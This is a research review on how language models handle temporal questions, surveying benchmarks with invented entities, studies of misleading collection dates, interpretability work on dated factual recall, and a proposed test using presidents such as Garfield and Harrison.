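A model can answer that Obama was US president in 2011 without comparing dates, because its training text connects his name with that year. To prevent this, a prompt can use an invented person, stating for example that Ilen Varro was president of Dorvania from 3 March 2004 to 9 May 2010. No training text links Varro to a year, so the model has to use the dates in the prompt or guess.

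Suppose the question is whether Varro was president in December 2008. A model that tracks time needs two steps:

1. Find the fact about Varro's presidency, with its start a (3 March 2004) and its end b (9 May 2010).
2. Check whether a ≤ December 2008 ≤ b. Both comparisons hold, so the answer is "Yes".

For December 2011, the second comparison fails and the answer is "No". None of the tests below involves filling in a missing year, so they cover only part of what Betley's questions require.

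*On the Temporal Question-Answering Capabilities of Large Language Models Over Anonymized Data* (Garrachón Ruiz, de la Rosa and Borrajo, 2025) calls step 2 "filter time" and treats it as one of four basic operations behind most questions about time. Its example of the notation is Obama's second term, written as 2013 to 2017. With only whole years, the rule would count him as president in December 2017, eleven months after he left office, so a question about a month needs more exact dates.

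A correct answer about Varro would show that a model can track time, but the model might still answer a short question about Obama from a strong association, without tracking time.

### Invented entities in Test of Time

In *Test of Time*, Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) built a large set of questions about invented facts. They objected that most earlier tests used well-known people and organizations, so a high score could reflect memory.

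A simpler remedy is to keep real facts and change the names. Xiong, Payani and colleagues (2024) did this for their dataset TGQA in *Large Language Models Can Learn Temporal Reasoning*, using replacement names from GPT-3.5. Fatemi and colleagues see three weaknesses in this method. A model might recognize the original person from the surrounding facts, a replacement name might belong to a real person and make the statement false, and GPT-3.5 might copy a fact incorrectly.

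They therefore used bare labels, E for an entity and R for a relation. A program wrote the questions as follows:

1. It drew a random network of 5 to 30 points joined by lines.
2. It gave each point a label such as E23 and each line one or more relations such as R21.
3. It assigned a start and end year to every relation and turned the result into a sentence, such as "E11 was the R21 of E23 from 1983 to 1985."
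4. It picked a question that the facts could answer, such as which entity was the R17 of E69 in 1932.

This produced 2,800 questions of eight types. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-4o, which did best of the five models, and the average for all five. The researchers ran the test in summer 2024, so the scores are for models that are now two years old.

| What the question asks | GPT-4o | Average of five models |
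|---|---|---|
| When a relation started or ended | 96.9 | 91.9 |
| How long it lasted | 88.9 | 74.3 |
| Who held it while another relation began | 75.7 | 64.3 |
| Who held it first | 73.7 | 67.3 |
| Who held it in a given year | 71.4 | 64.2 |
| Who held it just before or after someone else | 64.0 | 56.4 |
| How many entities held it in a given period | 63.7 | 54.2 |
| All the holders in order | 38.6 | 31.7 |

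The fifth row is closest to the Varro example. Its average is 28 points below the first row's, although both kinds of question depend on a single fact. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because the model has to recognize that a year falls inside a period. A question about when E69 became the R90 of E22 names both entities, so a model can find the right sentence by matching labels and copy the year. A question about who was the R17 of E69 in 1932 may match several sentences, and the model then has to use the dates to choose the right one.

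Accuracy also depends heavily on the amount of text. In networks where every point connects to every other, the prompt contained about 620 facts on average, and GPT-4o answered 51% of the questions correctly. In networks taken from Wikidata, with the names replaced by labels, there were about 25 facts and GPT-4o reached 94%. Size doesn't explain all of the difference, since GPT-4o did slightly better on one kind of network with 53 facts than on another with 34. But a failure to find one sentence among 620 is poor evidence about how models answer a question that needs only one term and one date, and it doesn't show that they answer it by association.

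The order of the facts also affected the scores, although reordering them changes no dates. The average was 59% when the facts were shuffled and 72% when the program grouped them by entity and then sorted them by start year.

Fatemi and colleagues tested calculations with dates separately. Models scored lowest on questions about the length of a period, averaging 15%, but about 21% of GPT-4's wrong answers and 25% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's were within a day of the correct one. Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025), in *Time to Revisit Exact Match*, object to this exact-match scoring because it treats a small error like a large one. The distinction matters for Obama because his term began and ended on 20 January, so a one-day error couldn't move any December into or out of it.

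### One question with and without real names

*Test of Time* includes one direct comparison between real and invented names. The researchers gave Gemini Advanced a dated list of head coaches of the football club Chelsea and asked who came before Mauricio Pochettino. Gemini correctly named Frank Lampard, who had returned for a second spell from April to June 2023. When the researchers replaced the coaches' names with E1 to E5 and asked who came before E5, Gemini answered E4 (Graham Potter) instead of E2 (Lampard).

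They take this as a sign that models may rely on remembered facts even when the prompt supplies the dates. But this is a single example, and the labels may have caused the error. E4 comes just before E5 numerically and is directly below it in the list, while Lampard's second spell is further down, on the same line as his first. A fairer comparison would use invented surnames or shuffled numbers, and repeat the question for many lists.

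### Correct answers without correct reasoning

Even when the facts are invented, a model can answer correctly without reasoning. Panas, Payani and Belle (2025) found this in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of LLM Reasoning* when they re-examined a method in which the model first turns a story into a timeline, then answers a question from the timeline.

Xiong and colleagues had used the same two steps with TGQA. In one of their stories, John Thompson owns the company Pearl Network from 1942 to 1967 and marries Sophia Parker in 1947. One type of question asks whether an event was still happening when another started, which is close to asking whether someone was "still serving". Thompson still owns the company when he marries, because 1947 falls between 1942 and 1967.

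Panas and colleagues expected errors in both steps, so they replaced the second with a program that follows fixed rules. They based it partly on Allen's interval algebra, whose 13 relations cover every way two periods can be arranged in time. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these relations include "before", "overlaps" and "during", and that rules for combining them yield new relations from known ones. For example, December 2012 is "during" Obama's presidency.

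The program did no better than the model, even though it makes no reasoning mistakes. Mistakes in the timelines seemed to limit both. Panas and colleagues found that the model reasoned less reliably than this result first suggested. It made reasoning mistakes, but made up for some of them by answering other questions correctly through shortcuts.

An example with invented numbers shows how the totals can agree. Suppose that the timeline is right for 80 questions out of 100, and that a wrong timeline always leads the program to a wrong answer:

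| | Correct with a right timeline (80 questions) | Correct with a wrong timeline (20 questions) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Language model | 75 | 5 | 80 |

The model's last five correct answers can't come from sound reasoning over its timeline, because the timeline was wrong. It may have guessed, or picked up a clue from the wording. Panas and colleagues say the effect on the scores was small, so these answers don't show that the model mostly guessed. But they do mean that testers should check which questions a model gets right as well as how many, especially with yes-or-no questions like Betley's, where a guess has an even chance of being correct.

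### Dates that a model can't have memorized

Another way to rule out memory is to ask for calculations that training text is unlikely to contain. Mazzia, Pollastrini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Multilingual Temporal Reasoning in LLMs*, asked models questions such as what the date will be in ten days if today is 2 August 2025. They told the models to give only the answer, much as Betley did.

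Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, answered 97% of the English reasoning questions correctly at medium difficulty. Mistral Large scored 82%, and the smaller Mixtral 8x7B scored 65%. Accuracy fell as the intervals grew longer, which suggests that the models were calculating and made more errors in longer calculations.

They also moved the dates forward, as far as 2095. Accuracy on the calculations hardly changed, although far fewer texts mention days in 2095 than days in 2025. But accuracy on questions that depend more on a memorized calendar, such as which weekday a date falls on, dropped sharply for most models for dates after 2050. A general inability to handle time therefore can't explain short wrong answers, at least for the better models. However, all of these prompts gave the model a date to count from.

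Recalling the relevant dates makes the task harder. Wang and Dong (2026), in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, wrote 600 puzzles in which a model has to find every date that satisfies several conditions. Some conditions concern the calendar, such as the month or weekday, and others refer to a historical event or to the president in office. If C(t) is the set of dates that satisfy condition t, the answer is the set of dates common to all of them:

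A = C(t₁) ∩ C(t₂) ∩ … ∩ C(tₙ)

A second version of each puzzle replaced the references with the dates themselves. The logic stayed the same, but the model no longer had to recall anything.

| Model | Must recall the dates | Dates given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.2% | 63.0% |

Both models could write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-4.1 solved 28 percentage points more of the puzzles when the prompt included the dates. This fits with a model being better at comparing dates than at finding the dates to compare. Some of the gap may come from missing knowledge, since the events include minor ones that a model might remember less well than presidents' terms.

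### An irrelevant date that changes the answer

A model may have all the relevant dates in its prompt and still use the wrong one. Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*, gave models two versions of a Wikipedia page, one older and one newer, that supported different answers. Each version came with the date of its last edit and a collection date, the date someone downloaded it. Downloading an old page later doesn't update its contents, so the collection date should not affect the answer.

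One question asked which team the ice hockey player Jordan Harris played for on 16 July 2025. The researchers exchanged two collection dates and left everything else alone:

| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Last edit | 30 August 2024 | 8 July 2025 |
| Team in the text | Columbus Blue Jackets | Boston Bruins |
| Collection date, first arrangement | 17 July 2025 | 16 July 2025 |
| Collection date, second arrangement | 16 July 2025 | 17 July 2025 |

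The correct answer is the Boston Bruins in both arrangements. But across 595 pages, five open models gave the up-to-date answer much less often in the second arrangement, where the older version's collection date matched the date in the question. When their answers changed, they mostly changed to the outdated one. The models gave short answers, with any separate reasoning stage switched off.

The table shows the loss in percentage points. The last two columns come from a separate set of 128 pages, on which the researchers also tried telling the models not to choose by collection date.

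| Model | Loss on 595 pages | Loss on 128 pages | Same 128 pages, told to ignore collection dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 40.1 | 37.9 | 42.2 |
| Phi-4 | 47.3 | 42.6 | 43.0 |
| Mistral Small, 24B | 51.4 | 47.7 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3.5, 35B | 37.6 | 39.5 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 48.8 | 52.7 | 50.8 |

The instruction made almost no difference. Explaining that both texts were archived versions of the same page didn't remove the effect either.

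These losses could mean that the models misused the dates, or that they matched two identical strings of characters without treating them as dates. Further tests favor misuse, because the losses depended on the dates' values and not only on their spelling. When the researchers wrote the question's date in words, as in "January 16, 2025", and left the collection dates in numerical form, the models still lost between 32 and 53 points. Swapping two collection dates that fell months after the question changed the scores by at most 6 points. A similar field that held no date barely changed them.

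The label had little influence. Answers also changed when the field held a publication date, or an administrative date that the prompt described as irrelevant. The models seem to have relied on a text because its date was close to the one in the question, whatever the text's date was supposed to mean. This doesn't fit every result, since the smallest Qwen model was unaffected when the older version's date was closer to the question's date but didn't match it. Oh and colleagues describe this behavior but don't claim to have found its mechanism.

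They repeated the test with 128 invented records, such as a fictional company that moves its headquarters from one city to another. Without collection dates, the five models chose the right version at least 96.9% of the time. Swapping the dates lowered their scores by 92 to 96 points, so they scored at most 8% in the worse arrangement.

This is strong evidence that a model can have an ability without using it, although it comes from an artificial situation. The Obama question contains no second date to mislead a model. If a model is similarly distracted there, the cause would have to be the link between "Obama" and "president", which Oh and colleagues did not test.

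### What the newest models do with the same records

Reasoning before answering reduced the problem in some models but not in others. On 128 Wikipedia pages, Qwen3.5's loss fell from 30 points to 11 when it could reason first, with other settings unchanged. Another reasoning model, Nemotron-3-Nano, still lost 52 points.

Oh and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra from OpenAI and Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic, both much newer than the models in *Test of Time*. Swapping the dates on the Wikipedia pages lowered their scores by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Memory can't account for most of their success with the pages, because without them Astra answered only 22% of the questions correctly and Fable 5.1 only 8%, even at high reasoning effort.

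On the invented records, Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 100% at high effort in both arrangements. At low effort, Astra lost 0.4 points and Fable 5.1 lost 14. The 14-point loss overstates the problem, because 255 of Fable 5.1's 256 answers in the worse arrangement included the correct place or name. It lost points mainly for adding other text or also mentioning the old answer.

Scores from two years ago therefore don't show what current models can do with a few dated facts. However, these records are simple, and neither result covers the long lists of facts in *Test of Time*. Betley saw the strange answers mostly in models that replied immediately, without reasoning first. Oh and colleagues could not reproduce that condition with either new model, because Astra has no setting that turns reasoning off and Fable 5.1 varies how much it reasons but always does some.

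## How names, offices and years are combined inside a model

The tests so far use only a model's answers. With an open model, researchers can also examine the calculation behind an answer and change parts of it. For the Obama question, this could show whether "December" affects the calculation or whether the model gets the office from the name alone.

### Recalling a fact without a date

A token's state is the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Each layer adds to this state in two ways. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part of the layer processes each token separately. For token i at layer l:

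state(i, l) = state(i, l − 1) + attention(i, l) + feed-forward(i, l)

The model predicts the next token from the last token's state at the final layer. Information moves only from left to right, so each token's state can depend on earlier words but not later ones.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, describe how a model completes a factual sentence. Applied to "Barack Obama held the office of", their account has three steps:

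1. Early feed-forward layers add facts about Obama to the state at the last token of his name.
2. The relation, "held the office of", reaches the last token of the sentence.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching fact, "president", from the state at the name.

They studied two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. In GPT-2, the state at the name "Iron Man" pointed to words such as "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Switching off ten early feed-forward layers removed about 88% of such words. To test whether the answer depends on the name's state, they blocked the last token from drawing on the name in several neighboring layers. This lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. They blocked several layers at once because information can pass through before or after a single blocked layer.

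Researchers can also replace a state instead of blocking it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran each sentence three times:

1. They gave the model "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and saved every state.
2. They added random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely.
3. They repeated the noisy run but put back one of the saved states.

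The effect of a state is then:

P("Seattle" with noise and the state restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in a middle layer, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. That state must therefore help cause the answer.

Finding information in a model's states is weaker evidence, because the model may not use it. In *The Geometry of Forgetting*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect from a model's states whether a fact, such as who leads a government, had changed since the model's training ended. The classifier worked well on all six models. Yet when they removed the relevant direction from Llama 2's states, none of 300 answers changed.

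Later work has revised earlier findings about where models store facts. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), GPT-style models rely heavily on early feed-forward layers, while models based on Qwen rely more on attention. The three-step account does not include a date in either case. A model that used only these steps would connect Obama with the presidency in any month, as the association view predicts.

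### What a year changes

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, extended this work to facts that change over time. They gave four open models prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", and kept only the facts for which a model gave different, correct answers for different years. The year affected the answer through two routes:

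- **Through the name.** In the early and middle layers, the tokens of "Cristiano Ronaldo" take in information about the year.
- **Directly.** From the middle layers onward, the last token takes in information from the year itself, and upper feed-forward layers turn it into a preference for one answer.

Putting the name's state from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another made the answer for the first year more likely and the answer for the second less likely. Answers for other years hardly changed.

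Either route alone could raise the right answer's lead for most questions, and their combined effect was roughly the sum of the two. The share that came through the name depended on the relation. It was 64% to 75% for "position held", which links people to offices, and 20% to 46% for sports teams.

Niwa and colleagues put the year before the name, but in Betley's Obama question, "December" comes after "Barack Obama". Because information moves only from left to right, the model's state at "Obama" is the same whether the question ends with "in December", "in June" or "in December 2020". The date can affect only the tokens after the name. This could make it easier for the link between Obama and the presidency to determine the answer, though Niwa and colleagues did not test prompts with the year at the end.

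Elbadry and colleagues traced how six models process the year by comparing prompts that differed only in the year. They replaced one internal state at a time and measured how much the answer changed. In the first half of the layers, replacing the state at the year changed the answer almost as much as changing the year in the prompt. In later layers it produced less than 5% of that change, because the information had moved to other positions. In four of the models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, it had moved to the position where the answer begins, and replacing the state at the name had almost no effect.

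In Llama 2 and Mistral, by contrast, replacing the state at the name produced 94% or more of the change. That can happen only if the year came before the position counted as the name, but in the paper's example questions, such as "Who coaches PSG in 2026?", the year comes last. The four models whose information went straight to the answer position are therefore better evidence on Betley's question.

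### Attention heads for dated facts

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for individual attention heads that matter for dated facts. They used three small chat models and prompts such as "In 2004, the president of South Korea was". For each connection inside a model, they estimated

S = log P(right answer) − log P(right answer with the connection removed)

and kept the connections with the highest scores. They did the same for facts that don't change, such as the color of the inside of a fruit, and compared the two sets. A few heads appeared for nearly all the dated facts and none of the undated ones. Park and colleagues call them temporal heads. Llama 2 has two, and the other models have one each.

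They then switched these heads off. The table shows the average probability, in percent, that each model chose the right answer from a fixed set of candidates.

| Model | Presidents, before and after | All dated facts, before and after | Undated facts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 80.7 → 75.6 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 |
| Qwen 1.5, 7B | 57.2 → 49.4 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 |
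| Phi-3 mini | 72.1 → 69.6 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 |

The heads clearly matter specifically for dated facts, since performance on undated facts barely changed. When the models went wrong, they often named someone who held the office in a different year. But the drop for presidents was only 2.5 to 7.8 points, so most of the ability to match a president to a year doesn't depend on these heads. Park and colleagues found further heads that seem to act as backups, which may partly explain why the drop was so small.

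Phi-3's larger average drop comes almost entirely from questions about defense budgets, where its score fell from 73.7 to 11.5. Without that category, its average falls by only 0.7 points.

The heads also contributed, though less strongly, when the prompt identified the year indirectly, as in "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens". They therefore respond to more than the digits of a year. It is unknown whether they respond to a month with no year.

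Park and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by strengthening a head's signal. They took the head's output from prompts about a year that the model had answered correctly, averaged it, and added it to a prompt about the same year that the model had got wrong:

new output = old output + λ × average output from the correct prompts

They set λ to 1, 3 or 6. In one case, the edit changed Llama 2's answer for Russia's president in 2009 from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, the correct answer. In Llama 2, the edit succeeded most often with one of the two temporal heads. It also worked with Qwen's temporal head, but had little effect in Phi-3. These edits strengthened a year already stated in the prompt, so they don't show that a temporal head could supply a missing year.

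### Moving a model to another period

In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to change the period a model writes from. They measured the average difference between the model's states when it wrote as someone from a past era and when it wrote as a modern person. Adding this difference to the states during a new task moved the model toward that era. When asked how to live a good life, a model steered toward Early Modern English wrote "Thou shalt know thyselfe first".

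The method also affected the content of the answers, but not reliably. After steering, an average of 26% of the people and things the main model named still belonged to a later period than the target.

This has little bearing on office holders. An and colleagues divided English into four periods, the last running from 1700 to the present. The presidencies of Washington and Obama both fall in that last period, so steering between periods can't show whether a model separates them. The researchers say the method captures the general spirit of an age better than particular events.

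*Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering* (2025) describes a more relevant method, which aims to make a model answer for a particular year even when the question doesn't mention it. The method records the model's states for a year such as 2010, then adds them while the model processes "Who is the current President of the United States of America?"

*Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) used a similar approach and found about 40 internal features that were reliably active for each year from 2020 to 2024. Strengthening these features didn't consistently override the model's present anchor. The researchers suggest that the model encodes the present redundantly, so changing some of the features isn't enough. If so, the model has a present anchor, but this doesn't show that the model would use it to interpret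 "December".

### Looking up a year or comparing dates

When a prompt states a year, changing these models' internal information about the year changes the answer, so they don't rely only on the link between a name and an office. This agrees with the TimeStress results.

Neither result shows whether the models track time or use learned links that include the year. Park and colleagues conclude that a model effectively treats a subject in a given year as a single entity, which fits the second explanation. "Obama in 2011" and "Obama in 2020" would then be separate entries, each with its own answer.

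Niwa and colleagues also tested whether the year adds the same general signal to every name. A signal estimated from other people and organizations reproduced at most about a quarter of the effect of the real state. This favors separate entries, because we might expect a model that placed every year on one timeline to use much the same signal for everyone. But the result would also be specific to each person if the model compared the year with that person's dates while forming the state at the name.

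An internal value for the end of Obama's term would be better evidence that a model tracks time. If researchers changed that value from 2017 to 2021 and the model then treated him as president in 2018, 2019 and 2020, it would be comparing years with the end of his term. None of these studies looked for such a value. The internal direction that links years to verb tense in OLMo2 isn't one, because it separates past years from future ones in general.

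### Replacing the state at "December"

No published study appears to have examined what happens inside a model when it answers a yearless date question. *Date Fragments* (2025) traces the parts of a date through a model to its one-word answer, "yes" or "no", but its questions contain full dates, such as "Is 28052025 the same date as 28th of May 2025?"

Outside researchers can't run such a test on GPT-4.1 because OpenAI has not released its weights. They would first need an open model that answers "Yes" to the Obama question but answers correctly when the question specifies 2012 or 2020.

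The natural experiment is to take the state at "December" from a dated question and put it into the yearless one. Taking it from "in December 2020" would not work. The year comes after the month there, so the state at "December" contains nothing about 2020, and replacing it would change nothing. The year has to come first:

1. Give the model "The year is 2020. Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?" and save the state at "December" in each layer.
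2. Do the same with 2012.
3. Give it the question without a year, after a neutral opening of the same length.
4. Replace the state at "December" with each saved state in turn, one layer at a time, and measure the change in the answer.

Let D be log[P("Yes") / P("No")]. The share of the year's effect that the replacement reproduces is:

(D after replacement − D without a year) / (D with 2020 − D without a year)

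A share near 1 would mean that changing the state at "December" alone can turn the "Yes" into the "No" that the model gives for 2020. It would also mean that the model can use a date in that position, and that its original "Yes" depends on what the state contains when the year is missing. If the state from 2012 also produced a "No", the replacement would probably have disrupted the model instead of giving it a year.

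A share near 0 would be harder to interpret. The link between Obama and the presidency might determine the answer, or the year might reach the last token without passing through "December". Repeating the replacement at the tokens after "December" would help distinguish these possibilities, but only in the early and middle layers. By the upper layers, the last token's state may already contain the answer, so copying it would show nothing about the date.

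Researchers should also block later tokens from receiving information from "December" in the original yearless question. If the model still answered "Yes", the month would not be necessary for the answer. The association view predicts this result, but the result wouldn't rule out the any-December reading, because "Yes" is also a correct answer to "Was Barack Obama still serving as president?" for some time in the past.

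The question about Nazis ruling Germany would avoid this problem if an open model shows the same difference between 7 and 12 December as GPT-4.1. The two versions of the question differ only in the day, so researchers could swap the model's internal states at the day and trace the effect through the layers to see where the 7th makes "Yes" more likely.

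## A controlled test that separates the explanations

No one appears to have published an experiment that distinguishes between these explanations. The experiment below is a proposal, so its tables contain predicted answers, not results.

The question "Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?" is a poor basis for the test because every explanation except the most-recent reading can produce a "Yes". More "Yes" answers would confirm that a model doesn't use the most-recent reading, but would not show what it does instead.

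### Questions on which the explanations disagree

Vision researchers have faced the same difficulty. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, compared nine computer models to find out which one recognizes handwritten digits most as people do. Such models classify ordinary digits almost perfectly, so ordinary digits barely distinguish them. The researchers therefore generated images that two models classified as different digits, such as a 3 and a 7. They showed 30 people 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. Each answer to a disputed image counts against at least one of the two models, because it can't agree with both.

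In its simplest form, their score for an image is

c = min{P_A(7), P_B(3)}

where P_A(7) is the probability that model A gives to a 7, and P_B(3) the probability that model B gives to a 3. The score is high only if both models are confident and they disagree.

The score can also compare two explanations. For illustration, suppose the association view and the any-December reading each give their predicted answer a probability of 90%. Both predict "Yes" for Obama in December, so the score is the smaller of the association view's probability for "Yes" and the any-December reading's probability for "No", or min{0.9, 0.1} = 0.1. If the any-December reading predicted "No" instead, the score would be 0.9.

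Choosing items this way has helped distinguish between models in other experiments. In *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022), randomly chosen pairs of faces did not show which of six models best predicted human judgments, but controversial pairs, on which the models disagreed, did. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) applied the method to text, replacing words in ordinary sentences until language models made opposing predictions. On those sentences, the weaker models predicted people's choices far less than half the time.

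### Presidents who were never in office in December

William Henry Harrison took office on 4 March 1841 and died on 4 April, according to the American Presidency Project's *William Henry Harrison Event Timeline*. He was never president in December. If a model answers "Yes" for December, an association could explain the answer, but neither the any-December reading nor the most-recent reading could. Applied to March, the any-December reading predicts "Yes", because he was president in March 1841, while the most-recent reading still predicts "No".

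Harrison has two drawbacks. He is best known for how briefly he served, so a model may have learned to associate his name with "No" in any question about whether he was "still serving". It may also associate March with the presidency, since the National Park Service gives 4 March as the traditional inauguration day from 1793 to 1933. That association, instead of the any-month reading, could produce a "Yes" for March and a "No" for December.

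James A. Garfield makes a better test. He was president from 4 March to 19 September 1881, which covers seven of the twelve months. He won the election in November, the electors voted in December, he took office in March, an assassin shot him in July, and he died in September. The American Presidency Project's *James A. Garfield (20) Event Timeline* has no dated entry for August or October, which suggests that neither month has a famous connection to him. He was president in August but not in October, so the any-month reading predicts "Yes" for August and "No" for October. A link between his name and the presidency predicts "Yes" for both, and a link that also includes the month should produce similar answers for both.

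Harrison and Garfield are the only US presidents whose time in office didn't include every month of the year, so a larger test needs other offices. Liz Truss was British prime minister only in September and October 2022, Kim Campbell led Canada from June to November 1993, and John Paul I was pope in August and September 1978.

### Truman on the 7th of December

For Harrison and Garfield, a model that guessed the year would probably choose 1841 or 1881 and give the same answers as one using the any-month reading. A question about Harry Truman can separate these two explanations. GPT-4.1's answers about Germany on 7 and 12 December suggested that it may fill in 1941 when a question contains the date of Pearl Harbor. The American Presidency Project's *Harry S Truman* gives his dates in office as 12 April 1945 to 20 January 1953. If the model guesses 1941, it should answer "No" to "Was Harry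 Truman president on the 7th of December?", while the any-December reading and the association view both predict "Yes".

A guess of 1941 and the most-recent reading both predict "No" for Truman, so the test needs a second question about Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was president in 1941. A guess of 1941 predicts "Yes" for Roosevelt, while the most-recent reading predicts "No". Asking about 12 December as well would show whether the famous date affects the answers.

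A "Yes" for Truman would not rule out guessing, because the model might use his name to guess that the year is 1948. A "No" could also come from a learned link between 7 December and Roosevelt. Letting the model answer in a sentence would help, because it might mention 1941.

The reversed question "Was someone other than Barack Obama president in December?" tests whether a model guesses a year, without relying on a famous date. On the any-December reading, the correct answer to both this question and the original is "Yes". A model that guesses 2012 should answer "Yes" to the original and "No" to the reversed version, while a model that uses the most-recent reading should give the opposite answers.

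### Someone who was never president, and someone who never existed

Alexander Hamilton, the first US treasury secretary, was never president, so the correct answer is "No" for every month, however the question is read. If a model answers "Yes", the link between his name and the presidency may be enough by itself to produce that answer. A model that answers "Yes" for Harrison in December but "No" for Hamilton is probably using the learned fact that Harrison was a president without taking into account when he held office.

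If the office holder is invented, a model can't rely on what it has learned about the name. The prompt could state that Mira Tolven was president of Dorvania from 4 March to 19 September 2011, the same months as Garfield's term, and then ask about June or December. Neither month appears in the stated dates, so the model can't answer by matching words.

Stating Tolven's term puts 2011 in the prompt, so a person may take "June" to mean June 2011. Listing Tolven among office holders from many different years would make 2011 stand out less.

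The predicted answers, for someone asking in October 2026, are:

| Question | Link between name and office | Any-month reading | Guessed year | Most-recent reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, December | Yes | Yes | Yes, if 2009–2016 | No |
| Harrison, December | Yes | No | No | No |
| Harrison, March | Yes | Yes | Yes, if 1841 | No |
| Garfield, October or December | Yes | No | No | No |
| Garfield, August | Yes | Yes | Yes, if 1881 | No |
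| Truman, 7 December | Yes | Yes | No, if 1941 | No |
| Roosevelt, 7 December | Yes | Yes | Yes, if 1941 | No |
| Hamilton, December | Yes, if the link is strong enough | No | No | No |
| Tolven, December | Yes, from the prompt | No | No | No |
| Tolven, June | Yes, from the prompt | Yes | Yes, if 2011 | No |
| Xi Jinping, December | Yes | Yes | Yes, if 2013 or later | Yes |

Xi, China's president since 2013, is in the table because the most-recent reading predicts "No" for everyone else. Without him, a model that answered "No" to everything would seem to be using that reading.

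The lack of a present anchor has no column because it doesn't predict a particular answer by itself. If this explanation is right, stating today's date should move the answers toward the last column.

### Changing one element at a time

Each question should belong to a minimal pair, two questions that differ in only one element. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) built larger groups on this principle by making small edits to questions from ten existing tests. The edits usually changed the right answer. One sentence said that an astronaut's career "followed a normal progression once" NASA had picked her. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of events and leaves almost every other word in place. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited questions than on the originals.

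The same approach produces these variations:

| What changes | Example | What the change tests |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Garfield to Rutherford B. Hayes, in October | The any-month reading predicts a change from "No" to "Yes", because Hayes served a full term |
| Office | Obama as president to Obama as senator | The association view predicts fewer "Yes" answers if the link is weaker. The any-December reading predicts no change, because he was a senator in three Decembers |
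| Month | Garfield in August to Garfield in October | The any-month reading predicts a change from "Yes" to "No". A link between name and office predicts none |
| "December" to "last December" | Obama | A change from "Yes" to "No" suggests that the model can find the latest December but had read "December" differently |
| A full date | Obama in December 2012 and in December 2020 | Whether the model knows his term and uses a stated year |
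| Today's date in the system prompt | No date, then 7 October 2026 | The lack of a present anchor predicts a change from "Yes" to "No" for Obama |
| The word "still" | "Still serving as president" to "serving as president" | Whether "still" triggers an association or suggests a year near the end of the term. The any-month reading predicts no change |
| Answer length | One word, one sentence, no limit | The exam-question hypothesis predicts fewer exam-style guesses without the limit |
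| Reasoning effort | Minimal to high | Whether an association controls only the quick answer |

A more precise test with the system prompt uses two false dates, October 2017 and October 2018. On the most-recent reading, "December" then means December 2016 and December 2017 respectively, so the answer for Obama should change from "Yes" to "No". The any-December reading predicts "Yes" for both. Both prompts contain a date that is well out of date for a current model, so neither the presence of a date nor its being out of date can explain a difference between the answers.

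The office test needs a separate check that the model knows Obama was a senator. More reasoning may not remove the strange answers, because Gemini's reasoning led it to interpret the mammoth question as being about any December.

Gardner and colleagues also propose a score called contrast consistency, which counts a set as passed only if the model answers every question in it correctly. For Garfield, a set could contain one question for each of the twelve months, and an answer could count as correct if it matches what one explanation predicts. A model that answered "Yes" or "No" at random would match a given pattern in all twelve months once in 4,096 attempts on average.

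As they point out, a contrast set can show that a model doesn't follow a rule but can't confirm that it does. If a model answers "No" about Garfield in August, it didn't apply the any-month reading to that question, at least if it can give the dates of his term. Even if its answers about Garfield fit that reading for all twelve months, it might still fail with Truss or Campbell.

### Measuring the answers

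Counting "Yes" and "No" answers hides small effects, especially when a model gives one answer almost every time. A better measure is D, the log-odds log[P("Yes") / P("No")] from the proposed test of the state at "December". D is 0 when the two answers are equally likely, 2.2 when "Yes" is nine times as likely, and 4.6 when it is 99 times as likely. An edit that lowers P("Yes") from 99.9% to 99% does not change the most likely answer, but it lowers D by about 2.3.

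Some companies don't make these probabilities available. Researchers can then ask the question many times and estimate D from the number of "Yes" answers, y, and "No" answers, n:

D ≈ log[(y + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)]

Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the result finite when every answer is the same. For models that reason before answering, repeated runs are necessary anyway, because each run can produce different reasoning.

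Replies such as "Year?" need a separate count. D compares only "Yes" with "No", so a model that gave such replies 90% of the time could have the same D as one that never did.

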